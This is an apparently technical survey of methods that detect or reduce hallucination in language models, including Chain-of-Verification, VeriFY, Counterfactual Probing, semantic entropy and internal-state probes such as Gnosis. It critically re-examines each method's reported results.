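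For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues added a step in which the model compares each checking answer with the draft and marks any inconsistency. This raised the share of supported claims from 56% to 71%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. That works out to roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported claims per biography before the check, and 8.8 and 3.5 after it, so the check halved the number of unsupported claims while losing few supported ones. An automatic fact-checker with access to documents scored the claims, so these figures include its mistakes.

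A check of this kind can also remove a defensible claim, as one printed example shows. A draft about the Mexican–American War mentioned the de facto secession of Texas "in the 1835 Texas Revolution". The checking answer gave 1836 for the secession, and the final version dropped the clause. The revolution began in 1835 and Texas declared independence in 1836, so the draft was imprecise but not false.

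The biography check takes many model calls, up to 1 + *s* + 2*f* for a passage with *s* sentences and *f* facts. With eight sentences and 17 facts, that is up to 43 calls. SelfCheckGPT, a rival method that compares each sentence with further samples, takes up to 37 calls for the same passage with four samples. In a separate comparison on biographies by GPT-3, the best SelfCheckGPT variant left 6.3 claims, 62% of them supported, and Chain-of-Verification left 9.0, with 69% supported. The paper does not compare Chain-of-Verification with a vote among an equal number of samples on the lists or the short-answer questions. The sizes of all these gains are out of date, because Llama 65B was far weaker than current models and had not been tuned to follow instructions.

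### Training the habit into the model

VeriFY moves the questioning into training. Its developers fine-tuned small open models on written traces, each of which shows a model checking an answer. One trace starts from the question of who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared:

- **First answer:** Dwight D. Eisenhower.
- **Probing question:** which US leader held office in the year that the strip first appeared?
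- **Independent answer:** Harry S. Truman, in 1950.
- **Second answer to the original question**, taking the probing question and its answer into account: Truman.
- **Consistency judgement:** the first and second answers name different people.

The trace ends in abstention. The check produced the correct answer, Truman, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two presidents is right. In another example, about the winner of Super Bowl XX, both answers are the Chicago Bears, so the model releases its answer. VeriFY therefore only withholds answers that fail the check, whereas Chain-of-Verification revises them.

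For VeriFY's training examples, the developers produced the independent answers by asking the model the probing question without showing it its first answer. The trained model writes the whole trace in one pass, so its first answer is in its input when it answers the probing question, as in the joint version of Chain-of-Verification. VeriFY therefore depends on the model having learned from the examples not to copy its first answer.

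Training on such traces makes their text more probable, so a trace that opens with the false answer "Eisenhower" would also teach the model to answer "Eisenhower". To avoid this, VeriFY masks false answers, which means leaving them out of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). The false answers stay in the traces, so the model still learns to write the judgement and the abstention that follow them.

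### Nine ways to probe an answer

The developers devised nine kinds of probing question, which they illustrate with a model that has named Toronto as the capital of Canada. For each kind, they trained separate versions of two models on that kind alone. In the scores below, precision is the share of released answers that are right, recall is the share of answerable questions that the model answers instead of abstaining, and F1 combines the two.

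| Kind | Probing question, in short | F1, Gemma-2-2B | F1, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Which Canadian city is the seat of the national government? | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| Comparison | If Toronto is the capital because it is the largest city, is New York the US capital? | 80.3 | 90.6 |
| Exclusion | If Toronto were the capital, which city would host Parliament? | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Time or cause | When and why did Canada choose Toronto? | 79.9 | 90.2 |
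| Inverse | Toronto is the capital of which country? | 79.5 | 89.9 |
| Category | Is Toronto a provincial capital, the federal capital or something else? | 79.5 | 90.1 |
| Implication | If Toronto were the capital, where would the federal offices be? | 79.1 | 90.2 |
| Source | Where is there official confirmation that Toronto is the capital? | 78.7 | 90.0 |
| Justification | Why do you say that Toronto is the capital? | 78.3 | 90.3 |

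Several of these are simple forms of counterfactual self-questioning, since they suppose that Toronto is the capital and ask what would follow. Rephrasing, the only kind whose example leaves Toronto out, came first for both models. That fits the finding that Chain-of-Verification works better when neither the input nor the question contains the draft's error. However, the differences are small, and only the top two places are the same for both models. Justification came last for the smaller model and third for the larger one, although the developers describe the ranking as consistent across sizes. Mixing up to about four kinds improved the scores, and adding more lowered them slightly.

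### What VeriFY gains and gives up

In their summary, the developers claim a 9.7 to 53.3% reduction in false answers, with a loss of 0.4 to 5.7% in recall. Those ranges are hard to reconcile with the individual results. On TriviaQA, the trivia question set that supplied the training examples, the variant called minimal masking reduced wrong answers by between 32% and 70% across eight models, and right answers by 1.2 to 6.2 percentage points.

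The trade-off is clearer in one model's results. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions under the scoring rule from the start of the report, with penalties of 1 and 3.

| Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 1% | 55.0 | 11.0 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 15% | 62.7 | 40.1 |
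| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 29% | 57.4 | 43.6 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 23% | 63.9 | 50.7 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16% | 64.6 | 45.2 |

Self-consistency needs no training. The model answers once, samples several more answers, and releases the first if at least half of the others support it. This gets most of the benefit of VeriFY with masking, which has only 0.3 points more right answers and 1.6 points fewer wrong ones. VeriFY takes less compute to run because it writes one long reply instead of many samples, but each training run took about 12 hours on four large GPUs.

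Knowledge probing trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions that it previously got wrong. VeriFY without masking produces more right answers and fewer wrong ones than knowledge probing, so training on the traces does more than make the model generally reluctant to answer.

The developers prefer the masked versions because those versions have the best F1. But masking mainly makes the model answer more often, which adds 3.8 points of right answers and 3.1 points of wrong ones. If the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times the benefit from a right one, the unmasked version is the better choice for this model.

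### Who does the auditing

Much of VeriFY's training signal came from outside the model being trained, which produced only the answers. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the probing questions and judged whether the answers were consistent. Its prompt for writing each question included the correct answer and an instruction not to reveal it. Reference answers also determined which of the smaller model's answers were false and therefore masked.

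After training, the model does the whole check itself, without outside sources. It may be drawing on its own knowledge, or it may have only learned which trivia questions look hard. One test trained Gemma-2-9B on traces containing other models' answers. With answers from the smaller Gemma-2-2B, from the same family, it learned to abstain on about 17% of questions. With traces from Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, it abstained on only 1.5%, barely more than before training. Hard trivia is presumably hard for both families, so a model that had only learned to recognise difficulty should have abstained more often with the Qwen traces. The developers suggest that each family represents uncertainty differently. The result is some evidence that the model really checks itself, though it doesn't identify what the model draws on to do so.

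### Whether agreement means truth

VeriFY releases an answer when the first and second answers agree, so the share of released answers that are right is a direct test of its central assumption. The developers trained on TriviaQA alone, then tested on three other datasets: NQ-Open, which has real search queries; FreshQA, which has questions that depend on current facts; and HotpotQA, which has questions that combine several facts. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B before and after training with minimal masking.

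| Questions | Right | Wrong | Released answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77% → 74% | 22% → 10% | 78% → 88% |
| NQ-Open | 50% → 44% | 43% → 24% | 53% → 64% |
| FreshQA | 44% → 38% | 44% → 28% | 50% → 58% |
| HotpotQA | 37% → 30% | 47% → 24% | 44% → 56% |

The habit transfers, since the model's wrong answers fell by more than a third on every set. But the model also lost 12 to 18% of its right answers on the new sets, against under 4% on TriviaQA, and on HotpotQA 44% of the answers that passed the check were false. The lead over plain self-consistency also shrank, to between zero and about two points of F1 for the two Gemma-2 models on the new sets. Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers on HotpotQA fell only from 32% to 30%.

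Agreement raises the odds that an answer is right, but how much depends heavily on the questions. Part of the link exists because models are both more consistent and more accurate on easy questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined this in models that carry out tasks in several steps. On tasks of medium difficulty, consistent behaviour still went with higher accuracy, by 7 to 34 percentage points. On the 36 hard tasks, whether consistency went with higher or lower accuracy depended on how strictly the experimenters matched answers. A developer can use agreement without knowing why it works, but it may be least informative on hard questions, where a check is especially useful.

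Disagreement between a model's answers is also an imperfect sign of ignorance. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions, with random sampling switched off. Human annotators confirmed that 92 to 98% of the rewordings they checked had exactly the same meaning as the original. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording still differed from the most common result across the rewordings. When models failed on the original, they often answered at least one rewording correctly. VeriFY most often uses a rewording as its probe, so it will sometimes abstain on questions that the model can answer, as with Truman.

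The more serious failure is when a model's answers agree but are false. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as consistent when a model's main answer and 15 further samples all gave the same false answer, even if worded differently. They compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If that pattern continues, consistent errors will make up a larger share of the errors better models make.

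Fresh prompts don't solve this. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, each in a new context and with no sign of which model had written the answer. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70 to 90% of its own. Hiding the draft in Chain-of-Verification prevents the model from copying it, but the second answer still comes from the same stored knowledge.

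Different models seem to make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Asking a second model the checking questions should therefore expose many falsehoods that the first would confirm, but could also introduce the second model's own mistakes. For specialist fields such as engineering, where details are often recent, *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends using outside documents instead. Dhuliawala and colleagues' comparison supports this, since PerplexityAI, a system with search, still beat their method on biographies of very obscure people.

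## Comparing a claim with false variants of it: Counterfactual Probing

Chain-of-Verification and VeriFY check a draft against a second answer. Counterfactual probing instead compares the draft with false versions of it. If a model has learned that the human heart has four chambers, its confidence should drop sharply when the number is changed to three. If it generated the number without having learned it, its confidence may be about the same for three as for four. *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Feng, 2025) presents a method based on this idea that needs no retraining and, at least for detecting errors, no outside source.

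### Four kinds of variant and one average

Counterfactual Probing first splits the draft into separate claims. For each claim, a model fills in templates to produce plausible variants that contain an error. Feng gives an example of each kind:

| Kind | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Einstein developed the theory of relativity | Newton developed the theory of relativity |
| Time | World War II ended in 1945 | World War II ended in 1944 |
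| Quantity | The human heart has four chambers | The human heart has three chambers |
| Logic | Rain causes wet streets | Wet streets cause rain |

The model then rates its confidence in the original claim and in each variant. The sensitivity score is the average gap:

*Sensitivity(s) = (1/k) × Σ |Conf(s) − Conf(c)|*

Here *s* is the claim, *c* stands for each variant, and *k* is the number of variants, which Feng set to four. The method treats a large gap as a sign of knowledge and a small one as a sign of confabulation. It combines this score with the variance of the confidence ratings to get a probability that the claim is false, and flags the claim if that probability exceeds a threshold. Feng describes the combination only as a "learned or heuristic weighting scheme", which isn't enough detail to recompute the final probabilities.

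Three invented examples show how the sensitivity score behaves:

| Invented case | Confidence in the claim | Confidence in the variants | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.7625 |
| Confabulation | 0.6 | 0.55, 0.5, 0.6, 0.45 | 0.075 |
| Consistent error | 0.9 | 0.15, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 | 0.725 |

For the known fact, the gaps are 0.8, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8. The confabulation could be a stranger's birthday, where the model has no basis for rating one date above another. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.7 would separate these two cases, but it would also pass the consistent error. This is because the score measures how much higher the model rates a claim than its variants, and a model can give a much higher rating to a falsehood it learned in training.

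Some repeated falsehoods are easier to catch, because a model may reject an answer that it keeps producing. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) gives a legal example in which a model mostly repeated the same false answer. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between samples, gave that answer a hallucination score of only 0.1. The paper's method, MetaQA, which has the model judge paraphrases and negations of its answer one at a time, gave it the maximum score of 1. Confidence ratings can therefore contain information that repeated answers don't. But *Trust Me, I’m Wrong* describes errors that a model makes with high certainty after a trivial change to the prompt, although it otherwise answers the question correctly. Existing methods of reducing hallucination were less effective on these errors than on others.

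### When the variants mislead

The formula ignores the direction of the gap. Suppose a draft says that the Berlin Wall fell in 1988, and the model gives this a confidence of 0.2 but gives the variant "1989" 0.9. The formula counts the gap of 0.7 as evidence of knowledge, although it is strong evidence against the draft. Using the signed difference, here −0.7, would fix this.

Variants can also turn out to be true. Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in both 1903 and 1911, so changing 1903 to 1911 produces another true statement. If the model correctly assigns high confidence to both statements, the small gap makes a correct claim look like a confabulation. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) warn in *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* that writing good variants may require knowledge of the field and that unnatural ones can lead to false conclusions. Feng reports failures in specialised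 fields for much the same reason, and also reports failures on subjective statements and statements that combine several related claims.

*Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty* (2026) prevents such overlaps in descriptions of medical images by excluding variants that could occupy the same area of the scan as the original. For example, it pairs "left kidney" with "right kidney". The method then looks for both in the image, so the comparison doesn't depend only on the model's stored knowledge.

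### Feng's results

Feng tested the method on 100 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, balanced between truthful and misleading answers, on 200 short factual statements, and on 50 errors collected from GPT-4's output. The table gives the TruthfulQA results. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the method flags.

| Method | F1 | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
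|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Probing | 0.816 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| Self-consistency | 0.786 | 80.1% | 77.2% | 78.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.774 | 78.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Fact-checking with outside sources | 0.752 | 77.1% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.721 | 74.8% | 69.5% | 72.0% |

F1 was 0.824 on the 200 factual statements. The paper gives no separate score for the 50 collected errors, and such a score couldn't have measured false alarms because that set includes no true statements.

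Counterfactual Probing's lead over self-consistency is small. If 50 of the 100 answers were false, both methods caught about 40 of them. Self-consistency raised about 12 false alarms and Counterfactual Probing raised 8, a difference of about four answers, which could easily be chance. Feng mentions calculating confidence intervals but doesn't report them with these results. Feng also chose Counterfactual Probing's thresholds to maximise F1 on TruthfulQA, and describes no similar tuning for the rival methods. Without the entity variants, Counterfactual Probing's F1 fell to 0.774, below that of self-consistency.

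The paper's reported accuracy of 85% doesn't match its other figures. Catching 40 of 50 false answers with 8 false alarms means 82 correct decisions out of 100. The figures for the other four methods are consistent with a half-false test set to within about one percentage point.

Eight false alarms among 50 true answers is a rate of 16%. At that rate, if only 5% of a model's claims were false, about four flags in five would be false alarms.

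Checking a single claim takes a moderate amount of time and computation, which adds up in longer answers. Feng reports an average of 3.2 seconds per statement, or about 54 seconds for a biography with 17 facts if the system checks them one after another. With four variants per fact, the system needs 85 confidence ratings, plus the calls that write the variants.

### Flagged examples with high scores

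Feng prints four errors that the method flagged and corrected.

| Original claim | Sensitivity | Corrected claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Nile is the longest river at 7,000 km | 0.72 | It is reported to be approximately 6,650 km long |
| The Berlin Wall fell in 1988 | 0.68 | It fell around late 1989 |
| The human genome has 30,000 genes | 0.71 | It is estimated to contain roughly 20,000–25,000 |
| Vaccines directly cause herd immunity | 0.64 | They contribute to it through widespread immunization |

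Errors should have low sensitivity by Feng's definition, but these four scores are close to that of the invented known fact. Feng attributes the flag on the Nile claim to "minimal sensitivity" to a variant about the Amazon, yet the table gives that claim a score of 0.72. The column may be mislabeled and contain the final hallucination probability. For the Berlin Wall, the gap may instead run in the wrong direction, with the model more confident in the variant's 1989 than in the claim's 1988. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so these examples aren't evidence that small gaps identify errors.

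It is also unclear where the right figures came from. Feng's rules for flagged claims mostly make them vaguer, by adding "likely" or "reportedly", turning a date into an approximate period, or replacing a number with a range. The date rule would change the year in the Berlin Wall claim to "around 1988", which is still wrong, and could not supply 1989. Feng acknowledges that the new length for the Nile relied on "external validation", so at least that correction was not closed-book. The rules can also damage correct claims. One of Feng's illustrations changes "exactly four" to "approximately four", which would make a correct claim about the number of chambers in the heart needlessly vague.

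Feng claims in the summary that these changes reduce hallucination scores by an average of 24.5%. The average score fell from 0.734 to 0.489, a drop of 0.245 points on the method's own scale, or about 33% of the starting value. The score does not measure accuracy and can improve without the answer becoming any truer. For example, a model may well be more confident in "around 1988" than in "1988" simply because the vaguer claim is harder to get wrong. Feng also reports successful intervention in 78.5% of detected cases without saying what counted as success. Human graders could have established a repair rate and a damage rate by comparing the claims before and after correction.

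### Later work on the same idea

No one appears to have independently replicated Feng's experiments. Feng reports consistent gains with GPT-4, Claude 3 and PaLM 2 but gives no figures for the individual models. Ermilova and colleagues cite the paper in a review of detection methods, but their own experiments test a different technique. Other researchers have tested the assumptions behind Counterfactual Probing, with mixed results.

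The method needs confidence ratings that change when the claim changes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 11 models by comparing confidence in answers with different meanings, after allowing for differences between rewordings of the same answer. When the models stated their confidence in words or numbers, the average gap was 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The gaps were 0.18 and 0.25 when the researchers instead used the probability that the model assigned to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The models generated the answers themselves, so the answers were probably harder to separate than deliberately planted errors. Even so, a small gap in stated confidence may only show that the rating hardly depends on the answer, whether or not the model made it up.

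Whether an answer passes any given threshold can also depend on how the request is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent ways of asking for confidence in the same answer can shift the score enough to change the decision.

The closest independent test of the idea comes from Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They argue that when a model knows little about a topic, seeing a claim is enough to raise its confidence in it. For example, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is might give 60% confidence to his birth in 1980 and also to his birth in 1990. Their remedy divides confidence in the claim by the total confidence in the claim and its rivals:

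*adjusted confidence = Conf(s) / max(1, Conf(s) + Σ Conf(c))*

In the invented examples, this reduces the confabulation's score from 0.6 to 0.22 and the known fact's from 0.9 to 0.62. The consistent error's score falls only to 0.56, still much closer to the known fact's than to the confabulation's. Wang and Stengel-Eskin likewise expect a model's misconceptions to resemble its correct beliefs on this measure.

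They then tested how well different scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance.

| Score | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer alone | 82% | 64% | 62% |
| Adjusted for rivals, using word probabilities | 85% | 73% | 66% |
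| Adjusted for rivals, using stated confidence | – | 61% | 60% |
| Self-consistency | 79% | 75% | 75% |
| Adjusted confidence and self-consistency combined | 88% | 79% | 76% |
| Probability of the answer as written | 82% | 80% | 77% |

When word probabilities were available, comparing an answer with its rivals worked better than using confidence in the answer alone in all three tests, but it beat self-consistency only with the small model on trivia. When the comparison used stated confidence instead, it did considerably worse than self-consistency for both large models, which is the opposite of Feng's ranking. This doesn't refute Feng's result, because the formulas and questions differ, but it is a good reason to doubt that the lead Feng found over self-consistency would carry over to harder questions.

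Wang and Stengel-Eskin used a small language model to give less weight to rivals that duplicated each other or didn't contradict the original claim. Without this step, the Qwen3-8B figure fell from 85% to 78%, below the 82% for confidence in the answer alone. Feng describes no such step, although the Curie example shows why Counterfactual Probing would need one.

The combined score suggests that false variants are most useful alongside repeated answers. In a preliminary test, Qwen3-8B's most likely answer was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of 1,000 questions, so the two signals are partly independent. For the two large models, though, the probability of the answer as written separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the combined score, and it required no variants. That probability is less suitable for long answers, where the same fact can be worded in many ways.

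## Looking for confabulation in repeated answers and internal states

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested two measures, the agreement between repeated answers and the probability the model assigns to the answer's wording. Both performed well compared with methods that use false variants, and neither requires the model to state a view of its own answer. One kind of check built on such measurements samples several answers and measures how much they differ. Another trains a small classifier, here called an internal-state probe, on the numbers the model computes while it writes.

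### Comparing a draft with twenty others

Sampling a model's answer repeatedly exposes its uncertainty, even when the developer can't see its probabilities. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Lionel Messi is a". A model has probably read about Messi many times, so it gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model picks one almost at random and will probably pick a different one if it writes the sentence again.

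SelfCheckGPT has the same model produce 20 more answers to the prompt, with more randomness than in the draft, and scores each sentence of the draft by how well the samples support it. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to compare them, including multiple-choice questions about the draft and a classifier that detects contradictions. In the prompting version, a language model reads one sample and one sentence and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. A "no" counts as 1 and a "yes" as 0, and the sentence's score is the average across samples, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.75.

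For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia articles, and annotators judged only 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 83 at finding false sentences, on a measure that averages precision over all thresholds, compared with 73 for random flagging. Manakul and colleagues report considerably higher scores for SelfCheckGPT. But because so few sentences were true, the test is a poor measure of how often a method flags true sentences by mistake.

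The prompting version also needs about 180 model calls to check a passage of average length (eight sentences), with 20 for the samples and about 160 for the comparisons. Later methods refine the comparison. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) scores single facts instead of whole sentences, and one module of *SelfCheck-Eval* measures how unusual the draft's words are among the samples, counting close synonyms together.

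### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Ten answers can use ten different wordings and still agree. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, therefore sorts the answers by meaning before it measures how much they vary:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A language model groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do.
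3. A formula turns the sizes of the groups into a single number.

In the simpler version, which needs only the text of the answers, the formula is

*semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the only share is 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0. Groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1 have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which contribute 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230. The total is about 1.28 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The fuller version weights each answer by the probability that the model assigned to it, and the two perform about equally well.

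| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy | Share of the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 6, 4 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.23 | 60% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 40% |
| Ten groups of one | 2.30 | 10% |

Self-consistency measures how many samples agree with the draft, so it would give the same score to the two cases where the largest group has six answers, if the draft belonged to that group. Entropy also depends on how the other four answers are spread.

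However, entropy is a score for the question, not for any particular draft. If ten answers fall into groups of nine and one, the entropy is 0.33 whichever group the draft belongs to. Self-consistency would easily separate these cases. Farquhar and colleagues largely avoid the problem by judging an answer generated with very little randomness, which will usually belong to the largest group. A system that samples its drafts with more randomness should also check which group the draft is in.

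One of their examples shows the method working as intended. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, Llama 2 70B answered that it regulates a signalling pathway called mTOR. Further samples said that it regulates the cell's internal skeleton, the exchange of genes during cell division, or the breakdown of fats. STARD10 actually transports lipids. Each sample is fluent, but the disagreement among them shows that the model was guessing.

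Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. The detection percentages here and below are AUROC scores, the measure Wang and Stengel-Eskin also used, where 50% is chance. Semantic entropy averaged 79%. Entropy calculated over exact wordings averaged 69%, as did a classifier trained on the models' internal states. Asking the model whether its answer was true, after showing it a list of its own alternative answers, averaged 70%.

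The grouping step can separate answers that agree. When Llama 2 70B gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Grouping also adds computation. Each new answer has to be compared in both directions with one member of every existing group, which takes 18 comparisons if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

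For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the draft into claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer, much as in Chain-of-Verification. The original model then answers each question three times, and the method measures how much those answers and the claim differ from one another. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 lesser-known people, the method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

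### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't detect consistent errors. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* makes the same objection to repeated prompting in general, which measures a model's confidence and not whether its answers are right.

Tan and colleagues measured how well existing methods detect consistent errors. For each model, they built one test in which every wrong answer was a consistent error and another in which every wrong answer varied between samples. The table averages their results for four models on science and trivia questions.

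| Method | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 88% | 46% |
| Probability of the answer as written | 75% | 56% |
| Model's probability that its answer is "True" | 79% | 66% |
| Internal-state probe, trained on the other set of questions | 89% | 75% |
| Internal-state probe, trained on the same set | 91% | 81% |
| The same probe plus a second model's internal states | 94% | 86% |

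The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. All the samples of a consistent error agree, so its entropy is close to zero by definition. Some right answers vary a little, which makes them look less reliable than the consistent errors and pushes the score below chance. The results for the other methods are more informative because the definition of a consistent error doesn't guarantee that they fail.

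Internal-state probes did much better than chance on these errors, so a model's internal states contain some information about them that its repeated answers don't. But Tan and colleagues trained these probes on consistent errors, using reference answers to identify them. The probes were less accurate on questions from a different set, and a deployed system will usually face questions unlike those in its training set.

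The last row of the table comes from a probe that also uses a second model. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, a separate probe reads the second model's internal states, and the system takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. For Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on science questions, its own probe scored 82.5%. Adding Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 87.9%, with 85% of the weight on Llama's probe. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the smaller model's probe no weight. For these errors, a much larger model's internal states were a better guide than those of the model that wrote the answer.

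### What misleading context does to the warning signs

A false statement in the prompt can produce consistent errors, just as training can. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) illustrates this with Qwen2.5-7B, which was asked who the president of the United States is. Without context, the model answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when it was trained. When told in the prompt that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it repeated the invented name.

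They measure uncertainty from the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With *a₁* to *a_K* as the *K* highest scores,

*uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)*

so higher scores mean lower uncertainty. Applied to the five scores they print for each prompt, the formula gives about 0.045 without context and 0.033 with the false statement. In this example, the model's uncertainty was lower when its answer was false. The measure is open to question, since adding the same amount to every raw score would lower it without changing any of the model's probabilities.

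The larger experiment used 3,000 questions from two sets that supply a supporting passage for each question. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the passages to contain plausible errors, and three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times. With the misleading passages, many questions went from mostly right answers to almost no right answers. Zhou and colleagues then looked at the tokens the models were most confident about in answers to questions that had gone from mostly right to mostly wrong. Uncertainty on these tokens stayed low, and in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B it fell further, when it should have risen because the passage contradicted the model's earlier answers. Part of the explanation may be that copying a name from a passage is an easy prediction, whether or not the passage is true.

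A false claim in the prompt is a serious problem for checks based on repeated answers, because every sample can repeat it and the agreement will look like knowledge. The claim might come from a bad search result or from the model's own confabulation earlier in the conversation.

Zhou and colleagues propose reading the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Many probes read only the hidden states of an answer's last token. Their method uses the uncertainty measure to select the most and least certain tokens, averages their hidden states and trains a classifier on the result. Most tokens in a sentence are routine, so the method aims to focus on those that reveal most about the answer's reliability.

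| Method | Average over three models and three sets of questions |
|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 64% |
| Uncertainty measure alone | 67% |
| Probability of the answer as written | 68% |
| Probe on the single most or least uncertain token | 72% |
| Probe on the tokens that contain the exact answer | 75% |
| Probe on the last token | 77% |
| Probe on averaged tokens | 77% |

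The probes clearly beat the measures that don't use hidden states, but choosing tokens by uncertainty worked no better on average than reading the last token. The averaged probe was better in five of the nine tests and worse in four. Zhou and colleagues found that the middle layers usually work best, but they have no principled way to choose a layer in advance.

They claim in their summary that the method captures the changes caused by misleading context, but the comparison of probes has no results for answers written after a misleading passage. The experiment shows that low uncertainty is untrustworthy in that situation. It does not show whether a probe would do better.

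### Gnosis: a small network that watches the whole answer

Gnosis, a system from the University of Alberta, uses far more of the model's internal activity. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) attach a network of about 5 million parameters to a language model without changing the model itself. The network's inputs are the final layer's hidden states for every token in the question and answer, and the model's attention maps, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a later one.

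Gnosis first compresses the hidden states to a fixed number of positions, such as 192, and each attention map to a fixed grid, such as 256 by 256. Two small encoders summarise the results, and a final stage combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is right. Because the compressed inputs are the same size for every answer, Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of length. An 8-billion-parameter judge took 930 milliseconds on answers of up to 12,000 tokens and about 2.5 seconds on answers of up to 24,000.

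Training Gnosis requires questions with known answers but no human graders. The model answers about 14,000 mathematics problems twice each and 40,000 trivia questions once, and a program checks the answers against the reference solutions. For the largest model tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, generating the answers and training Gnosis took about 12 hours on two GPUs and cost about $25.

Across five models, Gnosis scored 85 to 97% on competition mathematics, 83 to 89% on new trivia questions, and 74 to 83% on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions that was not part of its training. On trivia, four of the models compare as follows:

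| Method, TriviaQA | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B Thinking | Qwen3 4B Instruct | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 63% | 67% | 71% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 90% | 84% | 75% | 74% |
| Gnosis | 87% | 89% | 86% | 83% |

Ghasemabadi and Niu overstate their results when they say that Gnosis consistently outperforms large external judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on trivia with the smallest model, and on mathematics (92% to 85%) and MMLU-Pro (78% to 75%) with gpt-oss-20B. Still, Gnosis came close to or beat Gemini in most tests, which is impressive for such a small network, especially one with no store of facts to check an answer against.

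Reading the whole answer also seems to help. For Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis scored 95% on mathematics, 87% on trivia and 80% on MMLU-Pro, while a simple probe on the last token scored 86%, 71% and 69%. On trivia, nearly all the useful information came from the hidden states, while the attention maps helped more with long reasoning. Gnosis was also nearly as accurate after 40% of an answer as after all of it, so a system could stop a failing answer early and pass the question to a stronger model.

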